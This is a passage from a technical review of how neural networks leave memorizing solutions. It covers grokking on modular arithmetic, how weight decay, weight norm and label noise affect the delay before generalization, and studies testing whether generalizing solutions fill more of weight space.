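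Even this process may not completely remove the influence of the starting point. The curve ab = 1 has two branches, one with positive weights and one with negative. From (1, 6) the weights move along the positive branch to (1, 1), and from (−1, −6) they move along the negative branch to (−1, −1). Both endpoints have the smallest possible norm, and the start determines which one training reaches. These two compute the same function, but in a larger network two such low-norm points could give different answers on new examples. Boursier and colleagues prove only that the weights end near points where the norm can't fall further to first order, and there can be many of these.

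The theorem doesn't cover test error, so any improvement in generalization from the second phase depends on whether fits with smaller norms suit the task. It also assumes a smooth loss and weights that stay bounded without weight decay. The second assumption excludes any classifier that can separate its training classes perfectly, because its weights would grow forever without weight decay. In an experiment, Boursier and colleagues saw both phases in a small ReLU network fitting a curve through ten points, so the behaviour may not require the smoothness that the proof assumes.

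Both papers also assume that training avoids singular points, where the zero-loss set crosses itself or is otherwise irregular. Muşat argues that a training path will almost never hit one by chance, but weight decay doesn't move the weights at random. For example, if the label in the two-weight model is 0, the perfect fits are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, and weight decay leads straight towards their crossing at (0, 0). Boursier and colleagues face a similar difficulty when a model fills in missing entries of a matrix, and they leave it as an open problem.

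### Why the kernel regime fails on modular addition

These general theorems don't show whether the kernel solution is bad for a given task. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that it is bad for addition modulo p when the training set contains less than a fixed share of all possible examples. The average squared error of a kernel method is then at least half that of a model that always outputs zero.

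The proof uses the fact that an ordinary network treats the p numbers as arbitrary symbols. Its starting weights are random, so nothing in them marks 5 as the neighbour of 6. Renaming all the numbers would leave the task exactly as hard for the network. A kernel method has to fix its features before it sees any data, so the same features would have to work for every possible renaming, and no set of features can do that with a small amount of data.

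A network that learns its features can manage with much less. Mohamadi and colleagues studied two versions of the task with two-layer networks:

| Version of the task | Possible examples | Needed in the kernel regime | Enough with suitable weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether a + b = c | p³ | A fixed share of them | About p² |
| Choose the right c for a given a and b | p² | A fixed share of them | About p^(5/3) |

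The last column leaves out constants and logarithms. In the first version of the task, suitable weights fit the data perfectly while keeping the largest single weight small. In the second, they give a wide margin relative to the largest weight. As p grows from 100 to 800, the share of examples that is enough falls about eightfold in the first version and twofold in the second. In the kernel regime, the share the network needs doesn't fall.

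The lower bound averages over random starts, so trying another seed is unlikely to help. But the proof doesn't cover starting weights that already contain information about the numbers, such as an embedding made of sines and cosines. It is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that such an embedding removes the delay in generalizing.

In experiments, the features of these networks changed far more after the networks had fitted the training data than before. Starting with smaller weights shortened the delay and eventually removed it, but slowed training. When weights start small, their growth takes the network out of the kernel regime before it can memorize.

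Mohamadi and colleagues don't prove that the large squared error leads to wrong classifications, and a large error alone doesn't guarantee them. They show only by experiment that gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight finds suitable solutions. Their networks also square the signals in the hidden layer, which few practical networks do.

### Three forgetting clocks

Real training takes finite steps, and these disturb the quantities that gradient flow preserves. In the two-weight model, each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by

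1 − (learning rate × g)²

At the start (1, 6), g is 10. One step changes the difference from −35 to −34.65 with a learning rate of 0.01, and to −29.4 with a rate of 0.04. Das and colleagues found that after 20 steps the difference was still about −35 at the lower rate but only about −3 at the higher one. The difference stops changing once the model fits perfectly, because g is then zero, but conflicting mini-batches keep it changing. When the label cycled through 0, 1 and 2, SGD eventually brought the difference to about zero at both learning rates.

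Adam can change the difference faster than gradient descent can. It gives a and b separate step sizes, so the terms that cancel under gradient descent no longer cancel. Each step then changes the difference by an amount proportional to the learning rate instead of its square.

Das and colleagues turned these observations into three measures of how much forgetting a training run allows. With learning rate η and batch size b, each is a sum over all the training steps:

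- SGD clock: the sum of η²/b
- Weight-decay clock: the sum of λη
- Adaptive clock, for optimizers like Adam: the sum of η

The batch size appears in the SGD clock because larger batches have less noise.

The clocks explain why training for longer didn't help their image networks when the learning rate was low. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, the SGD clock reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 passes through the data and 0.012 after 5,000. The weight-decay clock also fits the results. At a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy varied by 17.4 points across initial weight sizes with the weight-decay clock at 0.94, but by less than one point with it at 4.7.

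The clocks are less reliable as exact measures. In a linear network, a weight-decay clock of 0.94 would leave 15% of the original imbalance between layers, but the image network kept nearly three quarters of its spread in accuracy. The calculation also ignores the gradual fall in learning rate, which roughly halves the weight-decay clock. We also cannot compare one clock with another, because an SGD clock of 4.7 still left a spread of 9.7 points.

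The SGD and adaptive clocks measure how far the imbalance could move, but it won't necessarily shrink. In the two-weight model, Adam without mini-batches moved the difference from −35 to about −27, then stalled as the gradient vanished. Das and colleagues therefore present the clocks as a way to organize their results rather than as a theorem about image networks.

### Label noise in place of weight decay

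Like weight decay, random noise in the labels can remove the influence of a large start. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a model that multiplies each input by the square of a weight and adds up the results. Only r of the d true weights are nonzero. From a large start, gradient descent without noise fits the data but generalizes poorly. They proved that SGD recovers the true weights from an arbitrarily large start if it adds a random error of +δ or −δ to the label at every step. The result requires on the order of r² examples and a suitable learning-rate schedule, and it holds with probability at least 0.9.

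The noise works because its effect on each weight is proportional to the weight itself. A weight that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its original value. Many such changes shrink every weight, while the loss restores the ones needed to fit the data. Gaussian noise added directly to the weights doesn't shrink them this way, because it is equally strong for large and small weights. HaoChen and colleagues proved that training with Gaussian noise may never settle, even when all the true weights are zero.

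However, the theorem requires enormous label noise. Up to logarithmic factors, δ must be at least τ²d², where τ is the size of the starting weights and d is the number of inputs. With τ = 1 and d = 100, this bound is 10,000, far larger than the labels. So the theorem shows that label noise can erase the effect of the starting point in principle, but it doesn't give a practical method.

Milder noise also helps in experiments. HaoChen and colleagues trained VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which have little noise of their own. Adding label noise raised validation accuracy by about 15 points, to the level of small-batch training, while adding Gaussian noise raised it by only about 2. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) suggests why moderate noise can be enough. In its analysis, label noise acts like a smaller α, so training ends closer to the L1 solution, although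 the training loss falls more slowly.

Label noise, like weight decay, can keep moving the weights after they fit the data. These results therefore limit a claim by Boursier and colleagues, who write that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. Their claim may still hold for plain gradient descent.

### What normalization and short training change

Many practical networks also contain normalization. The size of the weights in a normalized layer doesn't affect the output, so weight decay can shrink them indefinitely without worsening the fit, and training has no smallest-norm perfect fit to approach. As the weights shrink, the effective learning rate rises until the steps are too large for gradient flow to describe. Most layers in Das and colleagues' image networks are normalized, so this may explain their results better than the theorems about smallest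 norms do.

The theorems about drifting along the zero-loss set also don't apply to language models that make only one pass through their training text, because such models never come close to fitting it perfectly.

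## Grokking experiments on how networks leave memorization

The mathematical results suggest that a network can leave a memorizing solution but may need a long time to do so. Grokking experiments measure how long this takes.

### Modular addition

The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p. With p = 97, for example, 50 + 60 gives 13, and there are 97² = 9,409 possible sums. The network trains on some of them and has to predict the rest. It can fit the training sums by storing each answer separately, but it needs the rule to get the others right.

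Power, Burda and colleagues first reported grokking in *Grokking* (2022), using small tables like this one. Their networks soon fitted the training examples, while accuracy on the remaining examples stayed near chance. Some networks began to generalize only after hundreds of thousands of further steps. The delay was longer with less training data, and weight decay helped the networks generalize.

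In a typical run from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, by Manir and Rupa (2026), a small network trained on a fifth of the sums modulo 97 and fitted them all by step 1,000. Test accuracy then stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000. Memorization alone would give about 20% here. The network adds the embeddings of the two numbers, so it gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and about a fifth of the test sums are training sums with the two numbers swapped.

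The network changes more gradually than the jump in its test accuracy suggests. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that a trained transformer does modular addition by representing the numbers with sines and cosines and combining them with a trigonometric identity. The parts that do this form gradually while test accuracy is still poor, and the memorized answers fade afterwards. A network may therefore already be learning to generalize even if its test accuracy hasn't improved for thousands of steps.

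### Networks that never memorize

Many networks learn the rule without memorizing first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half of the examples of modular division. They measured how many passes through the data each one needed to generalize, and how many it needed to fit an equally large set of random labels, which it can only memorize. Larger networks memorized much faster. In the smallest networks that could learn the task, generalizing took fewer passes than memorizing, and generalization was not delayed. Grokking began at roughly the size where the two times were equal.

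A lack of room for memorizing doesn't explain this. The random-label tests indicated that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 examples, each with one of 115 possible answers. Storing those answers takes about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 weights. Networks with more than enough room still generalized immediately, because memorizing is slow when the data would fill much of the available capacity. Song and Ye fitted the formula

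passes needed to memorize ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × f)

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. At f = 0.5 this gives about 3,100 passes, and at f = 0.1 only about 37. For p = 197 and 199, no network size produced a delay in all ten runs. Whether a network memorizes first therefore depends heavily on its size and its data, even when every network starts from ordinary random weights.

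### Larger initial weights on ordinary data

Under ordinary training, image networks rarely show a long delay between fitting their training data and generalizing. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced one by using less training data and multiplying the starting weights by a constant. With 1,000 of the usual 60,000 handwritten digits and enlarged starting weights, a network fitted its training images quickly but improved on new ones much later. A film-review classifier with starting weights six times the usual size fitted 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps but began to generalize only at around step 1,000. The jump in generalization was less sharp than in modular arithmetic.

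To explain the delay, they minimized the training loss at each fixed weight norm. The training loss was close to zero at every norm above a certain value, while the test loss was lowest near that value and rose above it. A network with large starting weights can therefore fit its data without shrinking them, and then only a force such as weight decay brings the norm down to where generalizing solutions are common. If weight decay is the only such force, the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay and grows with the logarithm of the starting norm, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues.

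A toy experiment varied the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay. It trained a network to copy another random network from 100 examples, for 100,000 steps. From doubled starting weights, the network never generalized without weight decay, generalized slowly with weak weight decay, and generalized faster with strong weight decay. From halved starting weights, it always generalized quickly, even without weight decay. In these runs, the size of the starting weights determined whether the network generalized when there was no weight decay, but affected only how long it took when there was.

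Modular arithmetic produces grokking even from weights of ordinary size, which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explain by the embeddings. For modulus p, the rest of the network has to fit on the order of p² separate sums if the embeddings are disordered, but only has to separate about p cases if they are orderly, which takes smaller weights. Ordinary initial weights are therefore too large for the solution that generalizes. In their runs, the weight norm rose during memorization and later fell below its starting value, and keeping it small throughout training almost eliminated the delay before generalization.

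One of their results suggests that weight decay isn't the only factor. A network trained to predict a property of molecules started from tripled weights and had no weight decay, yet its test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. They attribute the drop to implicit regularization but don't identify its source.

### Why weight decay can favour the rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues asked why training with weight decay would lead to a general rule rather than a set of memorized answers. They treat the network as two competing circuits, or parts that each compute the answer in a different way. The memorizing circuit forms faster, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient because it gives the right answer a higher score for the same weight norm. Weight decay penalizes a high norm, so the network gradually shifts towards the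 generalizing circuit.

The rule's advantage depends on the amount of data, because each additional example increases the squared weight needed for memorizing but not for the rule. In a hypothetical case where memorizing needs one unit of squared weight per example and the rule needs 2,000 units in total, the rule needs less than memorizing when there are 5,000 training examples. If there are only 1,000, memorizing needs less, and weight decay should favour it.

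To test a prediction of this explanation, Varma and colleagues took a network that already generalized and trained it further on a dataset below the critical size. The network returned to memorizing, and its test accuracy collapsed. They call this reversal ungrokking. Near the critical size, they found semi-grokking, in which a network generalizes late and only partially.

In the reverse test, starting from a generalizing solution did not keep the network from memorizing when it was trained on a smaller dataset, even though the generalizing solution also fitted that dataset. This supports the view that training favors memorization when data are scarce. A failure to generalize from random weights would be weaker evidence, because the network might only have needed more time.

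The amount of training data also mattered a great deal in other experiments. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 different settings and estimated that doubling the share of examples used for training cuts the time to generalize to about a quarter, while doubling the network's width cuts it by only about a sixth. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights to compute a × b + c × d modulo 10. When trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, the network generalized in four of ten runs, and with 3,000 it generalized in all ten. However, in a network this small, memorization came only slightly before generalization, even on simple addition, so these runs are better evidence of whether the network learns the rule than of how it leaves a memorizing solution.

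### How strong the weight decay has to be

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on half of the sums modulo 97. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and tried eight strengths of weight decay, with ten seeds each. The last column below follows from the paper's other measurements.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalized | Mean steps to generalize | Approximate delay after memorizing |
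| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the total time about sixfold. The delay after memorizing fell about twelvefold, roughly in inverse proportion to weight decay, as the theory predicts. The total fell less because memorizing took several hundred steps at any strength of weight decay.

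The failures at the two ends have different causes. A weight decay of 5.0 was so strong that the networks never fitted their training data, so they had no memorizing solution to leave.

Truong, Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the delay:

delay ≈ (1 / shrinking rate) × log(squared norm at memorization / squared norm after generalizing)

In 60 runs at λ = 1, the formula's predictions of the delay were off by about 35% on average, and 57 were too high. The squared norm shrank at a measured rate of 0.0014 per step, which is slower than under weight decay alone. Weight decay shrinks the norm at λ times the learning rate, or 0.001 per step, and therefore shrinks the squared norm at about 0.002 per step. The slower rate makes sense if the training loss partly counteracts the shrinking. The paper instead compares the measured rate with 0.001 and describes it as faster than weight decay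 alone. The formula may still be useful, but this mistake is a reason to be careful with the paper's explanation.

Other groups have found the same trend over part of the range. In 20 runs from *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), those that grokked tended to generalize earlier with stronger weight decay. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, also found that runs failed with both too little and too much weight decay. But the workable range varies between experiments. Ootani's small transformer generalized in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0, although all the runs in the table above succeeded at 1.0. Manir and Rupa's transformer still generalized in all three runs at 5.0.

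Their experiments also show how misleading three runs can be. The average delay was initially 24,000 steps at a strength of 5.0 and 44,000 at 1.0, so they named 5.0 the best setting. When they used five seeds at each strength, the average was 50,800 steps for both.

### Delayed or trapped

A delayed network would generalize with more training, while a trapped one would stay in its memorizing solution no matter how long it trained. If a run stops before the network generalizes, its results can't show whether the network was delayed or trapped.

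In the sweep by Truong, Truong and colleagues, the runs at λ = 0.01 lasted only 15,000 steps, during which the squared weight norm fell by about a fifth. At λ = 0.1, the norm had fallen to about a seventh of its starting value by the time the networks generalized. If the norm at λ = 0.01 kept shrinking at the same rate, it would take about 137,000 steps to fall that far, so generalization was probably delayed in these runs. At λ = 0.001 the norm rose slightly, so we can't make the same estimate.

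Manir and Rupa's sweep of a four-layer network trained with SGD gives stronger evidence. They allowed 400,000 steps and ran three seeds at each strength:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalized | Mean delay in steps | λ × delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
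| 0.002 | never memorized | – | – |

The product of delay and weight decay, shown in the last column, hardly changes, so the delay is almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. If the product stays near 22, the delay at a weight decay of 0.00005 should be about 440,000 steps, slightly longer than the runs lasted. One of the three runs at that setting generalized just before the end. At 0.00001, the delay should be over two million steps. The apparent boundary between success and failure is therefore about where a smooth trend would cross the time limit.

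A limit on training time may also explain some reports that networks need a minimum amount of data to generalize. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, found that transformers trained on 20% of modular sums did not generalize in 30,000 iterations, and they describe grokking with that little data as impossible. Manir and Rupa also trained transformers on 20% of the sums, with the same strength of weight decay. All five generalized, but only after 32,000 to 80,000 steps, so a limit of 30,000 steps would have missed them all. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments differ in network size and other details.

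Kataria suggests that when weight decay is below about 1.0, memorizing solutions are stable and training longer doesn't help, but the evidence doesn't support this. Kataria stopped all runs at 150,000 steps, and many with weaker weight decay had generalized by then. In one setting with a weight decay of 0.1, all five repeated runs generalized after about 13,000 steps.

Near such a boundary, tiny differences can determine whether a run generalizes before training ends. Ootani started every run from the same pretrained weights and compared pairs of runs that shared their data and the order of examples. The runs in each pair differed only in the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. In 49 of 300 pairs, one run generalized and the other did not, so the starting weights alone could not have determined the outcome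 in those pairs. The number of threads had no detectable effect on the overall success rate. The runs lasted at most 1,500 passes through the data, so some of the failed runs might have generalized with more training.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

Weight decay and generalization go together in these sweeps, but weight decay changes many things during training. To isolate the effect of the weight norm, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), from the same research group as the sweep, controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained a two-layer network on sums modulo 59 in the ordinary way. The network generalized when its norm was about 55, and this value hardly changed when the share of sums used for training rose from 30% to 65%, so the norm looks like a threshold that the network has to reach.

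They then repeated the training and intervened after memorization. After each step they multiplied all the weights by a common factor, which kept the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at generalization. Each entry is the median number of steps to generalize over 16 seeds:

| Held norm, relative to usual | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
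| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so the usual value isn't a threshold. Up to about 1.25 times the usual norm, the time followed

steps to generalize ∝ e^(7.6 × relative norm)

Each increase of 0.1 in the relative norm roughly doubled the time. Above that range, the time grew more slowly than the formula predicts. The pattern held for four task sizes.

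The group had earlier interpreted the slowest case as a failure to generalize. With the norm 30% above usual and a learning rate of 0.001, no network generalized within the original limit of 20,000 steps. Most generalized by 30,000, and when the group repeated this case with two task sizes and a limit of 160,000 steps, every network did. This is the clearest example of a delay that looked like permanent memorization. The result doesn't rule out permanent memorization at much higher norms, which the group didn't test.

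The intervention also separates the norm from the effect of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor, and the rescaling reverses this. Only the small gradient that remains in classification still moves the network. A network can therefore leave memorization without its norm falling, although it takes longer if the norm is high.

Lyle and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the effective learning rate controls grokking. Under Adam, this is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its usual value cuts the effective rate by only about a third, yet it made generalization 19 times slower. Raising the learning rate eightfold made generalization only about two to three times faster. So the effective learning rate can't account for most of the delay in this network. Lyle and colleagues studied networks with normalization steps,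 which this one doesn't have, so each finding may hold for its own kind of network.

When Truong, Doan and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the time to generalize stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting from unusually small weights did not speed up generalization, because the weight norm soon returned to its usual path.

That last result seems to conflict with *Omnigrok* and with Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that smaller starting weights shorten the delay. Strong weight decay is a likely reason. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight-decay clock of Das and colleagues reaches about 4 by the time the network generalizes. That is close to the value that removed nearly all the influence of initial weight size in their image networks. By this measure, the size of the starting weights has little influence left when the network generalizes.

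### Where the link with the norm weakens

Normalization steps undo changes in the size of the weights before them, so the total norm shouldn't matter much in a network that has them. Truong, Doan and colleagues tested this on a one-layer attention model with and without normalization. Without normalization, the delay was even more sensitive to the norm than before. The median time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times. With normalization, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value at most roughly doubled the delay. Only the final layer, which has no normalization after it, still had nearly the same norm each time the network generalized.

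Most large networks contain normalization, so this limits how far we can extend the result. It also fits an experiment by Verma, in which limiting the weight norm of a normalized transformer did not change how its attention units specialized after grokking, but resetting those units did.

The link also changed with the task. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on only a few of the input bits, the norm at generalization varied with the amount of data. Holding the norm high delayed generalization no more than weak weight decay did. Truong, Doan and colleagues suggest that parity has many generalizing solutions over a range of norms, while modular addition has essentially one, but they didn't test this explanation.

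Kataria found that the norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize (rank correlation 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But Kataria tracked the norm in only 20 runs, and the result appears to rest on the 14 that had a clear delay before generalizing. With so few runs, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The runs also differed in data, learning rate and weight decay, all of which affect the delay.

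The formula of Truong, Truong and colleagues suggests another reason for the weak correlation. In it, the delay depends on the norm only through a logarithm, so doubling the norm changes the delay much less than a tenfold change in weight decay does. In all 14 of Kataria's runs, the norm fell between memorization and generalization, typically to 42% of its value at memorization, and runs in which it fell faster generalized sooner. Kataria's results are evidence against using the norm at memorization to predict when a network will generalize, but they are consistent with the view that the norm falls as networks trained with weight decay generalize.

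Which connections a network has, and not just how large its weights are, can affect how long it takes to generalize after memorizing. In *Grokking tickets* (2023), Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo compared full networks with sparse ones that kept only selected connections. The sparse networks generalized faster than full networks with the same weight norm.

### Leaving without weight decay

Without weight decay, a network trained on regression with plain gradient descent can get stuck at a solution that memorizes the training data. In classification, some gradient should always remain, but rounding can eliminate it. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. When the score of the right answer is about 17 higher than the others, the computed loss can therefore round to zero, and the gradient from that example disappears.

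According to Ootani, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) found that rounding errors prevent grokking when there is no regularization. Prieto and colleagues fixed this with a more stable way of turning scores into probabilities. Some networks that seem trapped in a memorizing solution may therefore be stuck because of rounding, which can be fixed without adding weight decay.

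Singh and colleagues used this more stable method and report grokking with no weight decay and a growing weight norm. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential for grokking. However, they trained each of these networks with a teacher, a network that had already grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113. The new network learned the same operation modulo 107 and was trained to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. Without a teacher, networks trained on 30% of the examples with Adam and no weight decay did not generalize in 15,000 iterations, while those with weight decay did.

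The experiment shows that the norm can grow while a network learns to generalize. It is weaker evidence that a network can leave memorization on its own without weight decay, because the teacher supplies information about the rule. GrokTransfer also takes part of the solution from another model, by copying an embedding from a smaller network.

Other studies show more directly that grokking does not require the weight norm to fall. *Progress measures for grokking on real-world tasks* (Golechha, 2024) reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay and with a rising norm. *Grokking beyond the Euclidean norm of model parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) reported grokking with penalties that favour other kinds of simplicity, such as few nonzero weights, and the weight norm often grew as the networks generalized. It also found that making a network deeper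 could cause grokking without any explicit penalty.

These results show that grokking does not always require the weight norm to fall. They are compatible with the norm-holding experiment, in which networks generalized at every norm tested and differed only in how long they took. Together, the findings suggest that a network leaves memorization when something in training persistently favours the rule over the stored answers. Weight decay does this in modular arithmetic, but other penalties can too.

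### Starting in a memorizing solution

Most networks in grokking experiments start from random weights and memorize correct answers during ordinary training. A network that was first trained on random labels starts with weights that encode wrong answers, and those weights may lie in a part of weight space that ordinary training never reaches. Grokking shows that networks can leave the memorizing solutions that ordinary training produces, but we can't assume that they leave other memorizing solutions as easily.

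The norm-holding experiment comes closest to starting training from a memorizing solution. Runs with the same seed and learning rate had identical weights until after memorization and differed only in the norm the researchers imposed afterward. At a learning rate of 0.001, the median time to generalize ranged from about 1,500 to 28,000 steps. The same memorizing weights can therefore lead to a short or a very long delay, depending on how training continues. But the researchers did not compare different memorizing solutions under the same later training.

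Two other experiments start from networks that already generalize. One is the reverse test by Varma and colleagues. In the other, Singh and colleagues took a network that had grokked arithmetic with one modulus and trained it on a different modulus. It generalized on the new task without the usual delay. A network can therefore skip the memorizing phase when its starting weights contain features that suit the new task.

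In the image experiments, networks first trained on random labels start from a memorizing solution. But these experiments mainly compared final accuracy, and did not measure how the time networks take to leave that solution depends on weight decay or the weight norm.

Modular addition would allow a more precise test. Researchers could first train a network on random answers, then switch to the correct ones, using several strengths of weight decay and a long time limit. If only the norm of the weights affects the delay before the network generalizes, the formula of Truong, Truong and colleagues predicts a modest increase. Doubling the norm at memorization would add about log(4) / 0.0014, or roughly 1,000 steps, at λ = 1, and about 10,000 steps at λ = 0.1. A much longer delay would mean that the location of the memorizing solution also has an effect, for instance because a barrier of higher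 loss surrounds it or because few paths lead out.

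## Measurements of how much weight space each kind of solution fills

Every grokking experiment trains a network from some starting point, so the effects of the start, the optimizer and the architecture are hard to separate. One way to isolate the architecture is to skip training. Researchers instead draw complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training examples. No optimizer moves the weights or favours one perfect fit over another, so if the resulting networks do well on new examples, the reason must be the architecture and the data.

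In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) call this procedure guess and check. Its chance of finding a given kind of solution is proportional to that kind's volume, the share of weight space it fills. The volume hypothesis holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize fill far more space than those that memorize. If so, almost any method that finds a perfect fit would usually find one that generalizes.

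Guess and check is extremely slow, so direct tests of the hypothesis use tiny training sets. With two classes, a network that labelled images at random would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 draws on average, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion.

### The dispute over guess and check

Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalized about as well as SGD, and concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture, with the implicit regularization of SGD secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit the images perfectly. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. When they started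 SGD from smaller weights, as is standard, it reached 96.3%.

Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change which class these networks predict. But SGD depends on the size of the weights. Large weights produce large scores, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, and training stops with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the images. The original comparison was therefore between random guessing and SGD from an unusually bad start.

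Peleg and Hein also started SGD from perfect fits found by guess and check. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, to about the level that SGD reaches from ordinary starts. These starts did not trap SGD as random-label starts do. A likely reason is that a random fit classifies its training examples correctly by only a small margin, which leaves a substantial gradient.

They conclude that the solutions SGD finds fill only a small part of the space of perfect fits. Making the networks wider improved SGD but not guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged. These results come from tasks with two classes and at most 32 training images.

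Studies with more data had the opposite result. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) estimated how much weight space different solutions fill in a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, those that filled the most space had very high test accuracy. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to several tasks, using methods from molecular simulation. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that solutions fill. According to the 2026 journal version, high-entropy solutions generally did better than those SGD reached, especially in narrow networks.

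### Counting weight settings

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two sides had used very different amounts of data. To study the sizes in between, they used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings, a number with almost 23,000 digits. Nobody can check them all, but the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, can estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

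1. Begin with some setting of the weights and the same estimate for every combination.
2. Flip a few weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with probability (estimate for the old combination) / (estimate for the new one), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the network's current combination by a factor, which is about 2.718 at first.
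5. Once the network has visited every combination about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

If the estimate for a combination is too low, step 3 brings the network to that combination too often, and step 4 raises the estimate. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took about 27 days, even though the search covered only nearly perfect fits and a limited range of test accuracy.

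Among the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, one test accuracy is so common that a setting drawn at random would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. Pakman and colleagues compared this value with the accuracy of the same networks after gradient training on all the examples at once. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing instead of the digits in MNIST.

| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient training | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient training |
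| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient training fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. This could reconcile the earlier results, because Peleg and Hein used so few images that random fits were much worse than trained networks, while Yang and colleagues used enough for the typical random fit to perform as well.

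The claim that the gap between random fits and gradient-trained networks eventually closes is an extrapolation. Pakman and colleagues made twelve comparisons, covering three architectures, two datasets, and training with and without mini-batches. The gap narrowed between 30 and 300 images in all twelve, but it widened between 300 and 600 in four, and gradient training was still ahead in every comparison at 600. Whether the gap narrows also depends on how we measure it. The ratio of errors grew on MNIST, where random fits of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

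The binary weights are another limitation. Every setting has the same weight norm, so these networks can't show the effects of weight size, which matter a lot in ordinary training. The earlier studies disagreed about networks with continuous weights, and nobody has yet measured the same transition in that kind of network.

### Why more data favours good solutions

A short calculation shows why the amount of data should matter. Suppose that a setting of the weights gives the right answer on a share q of all possible examples. It then fits n randomly chosen training examples with probability qⁿ, so on average

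number of perfect fits with accuracy q = number of all settings with accuracy q × qⁿ

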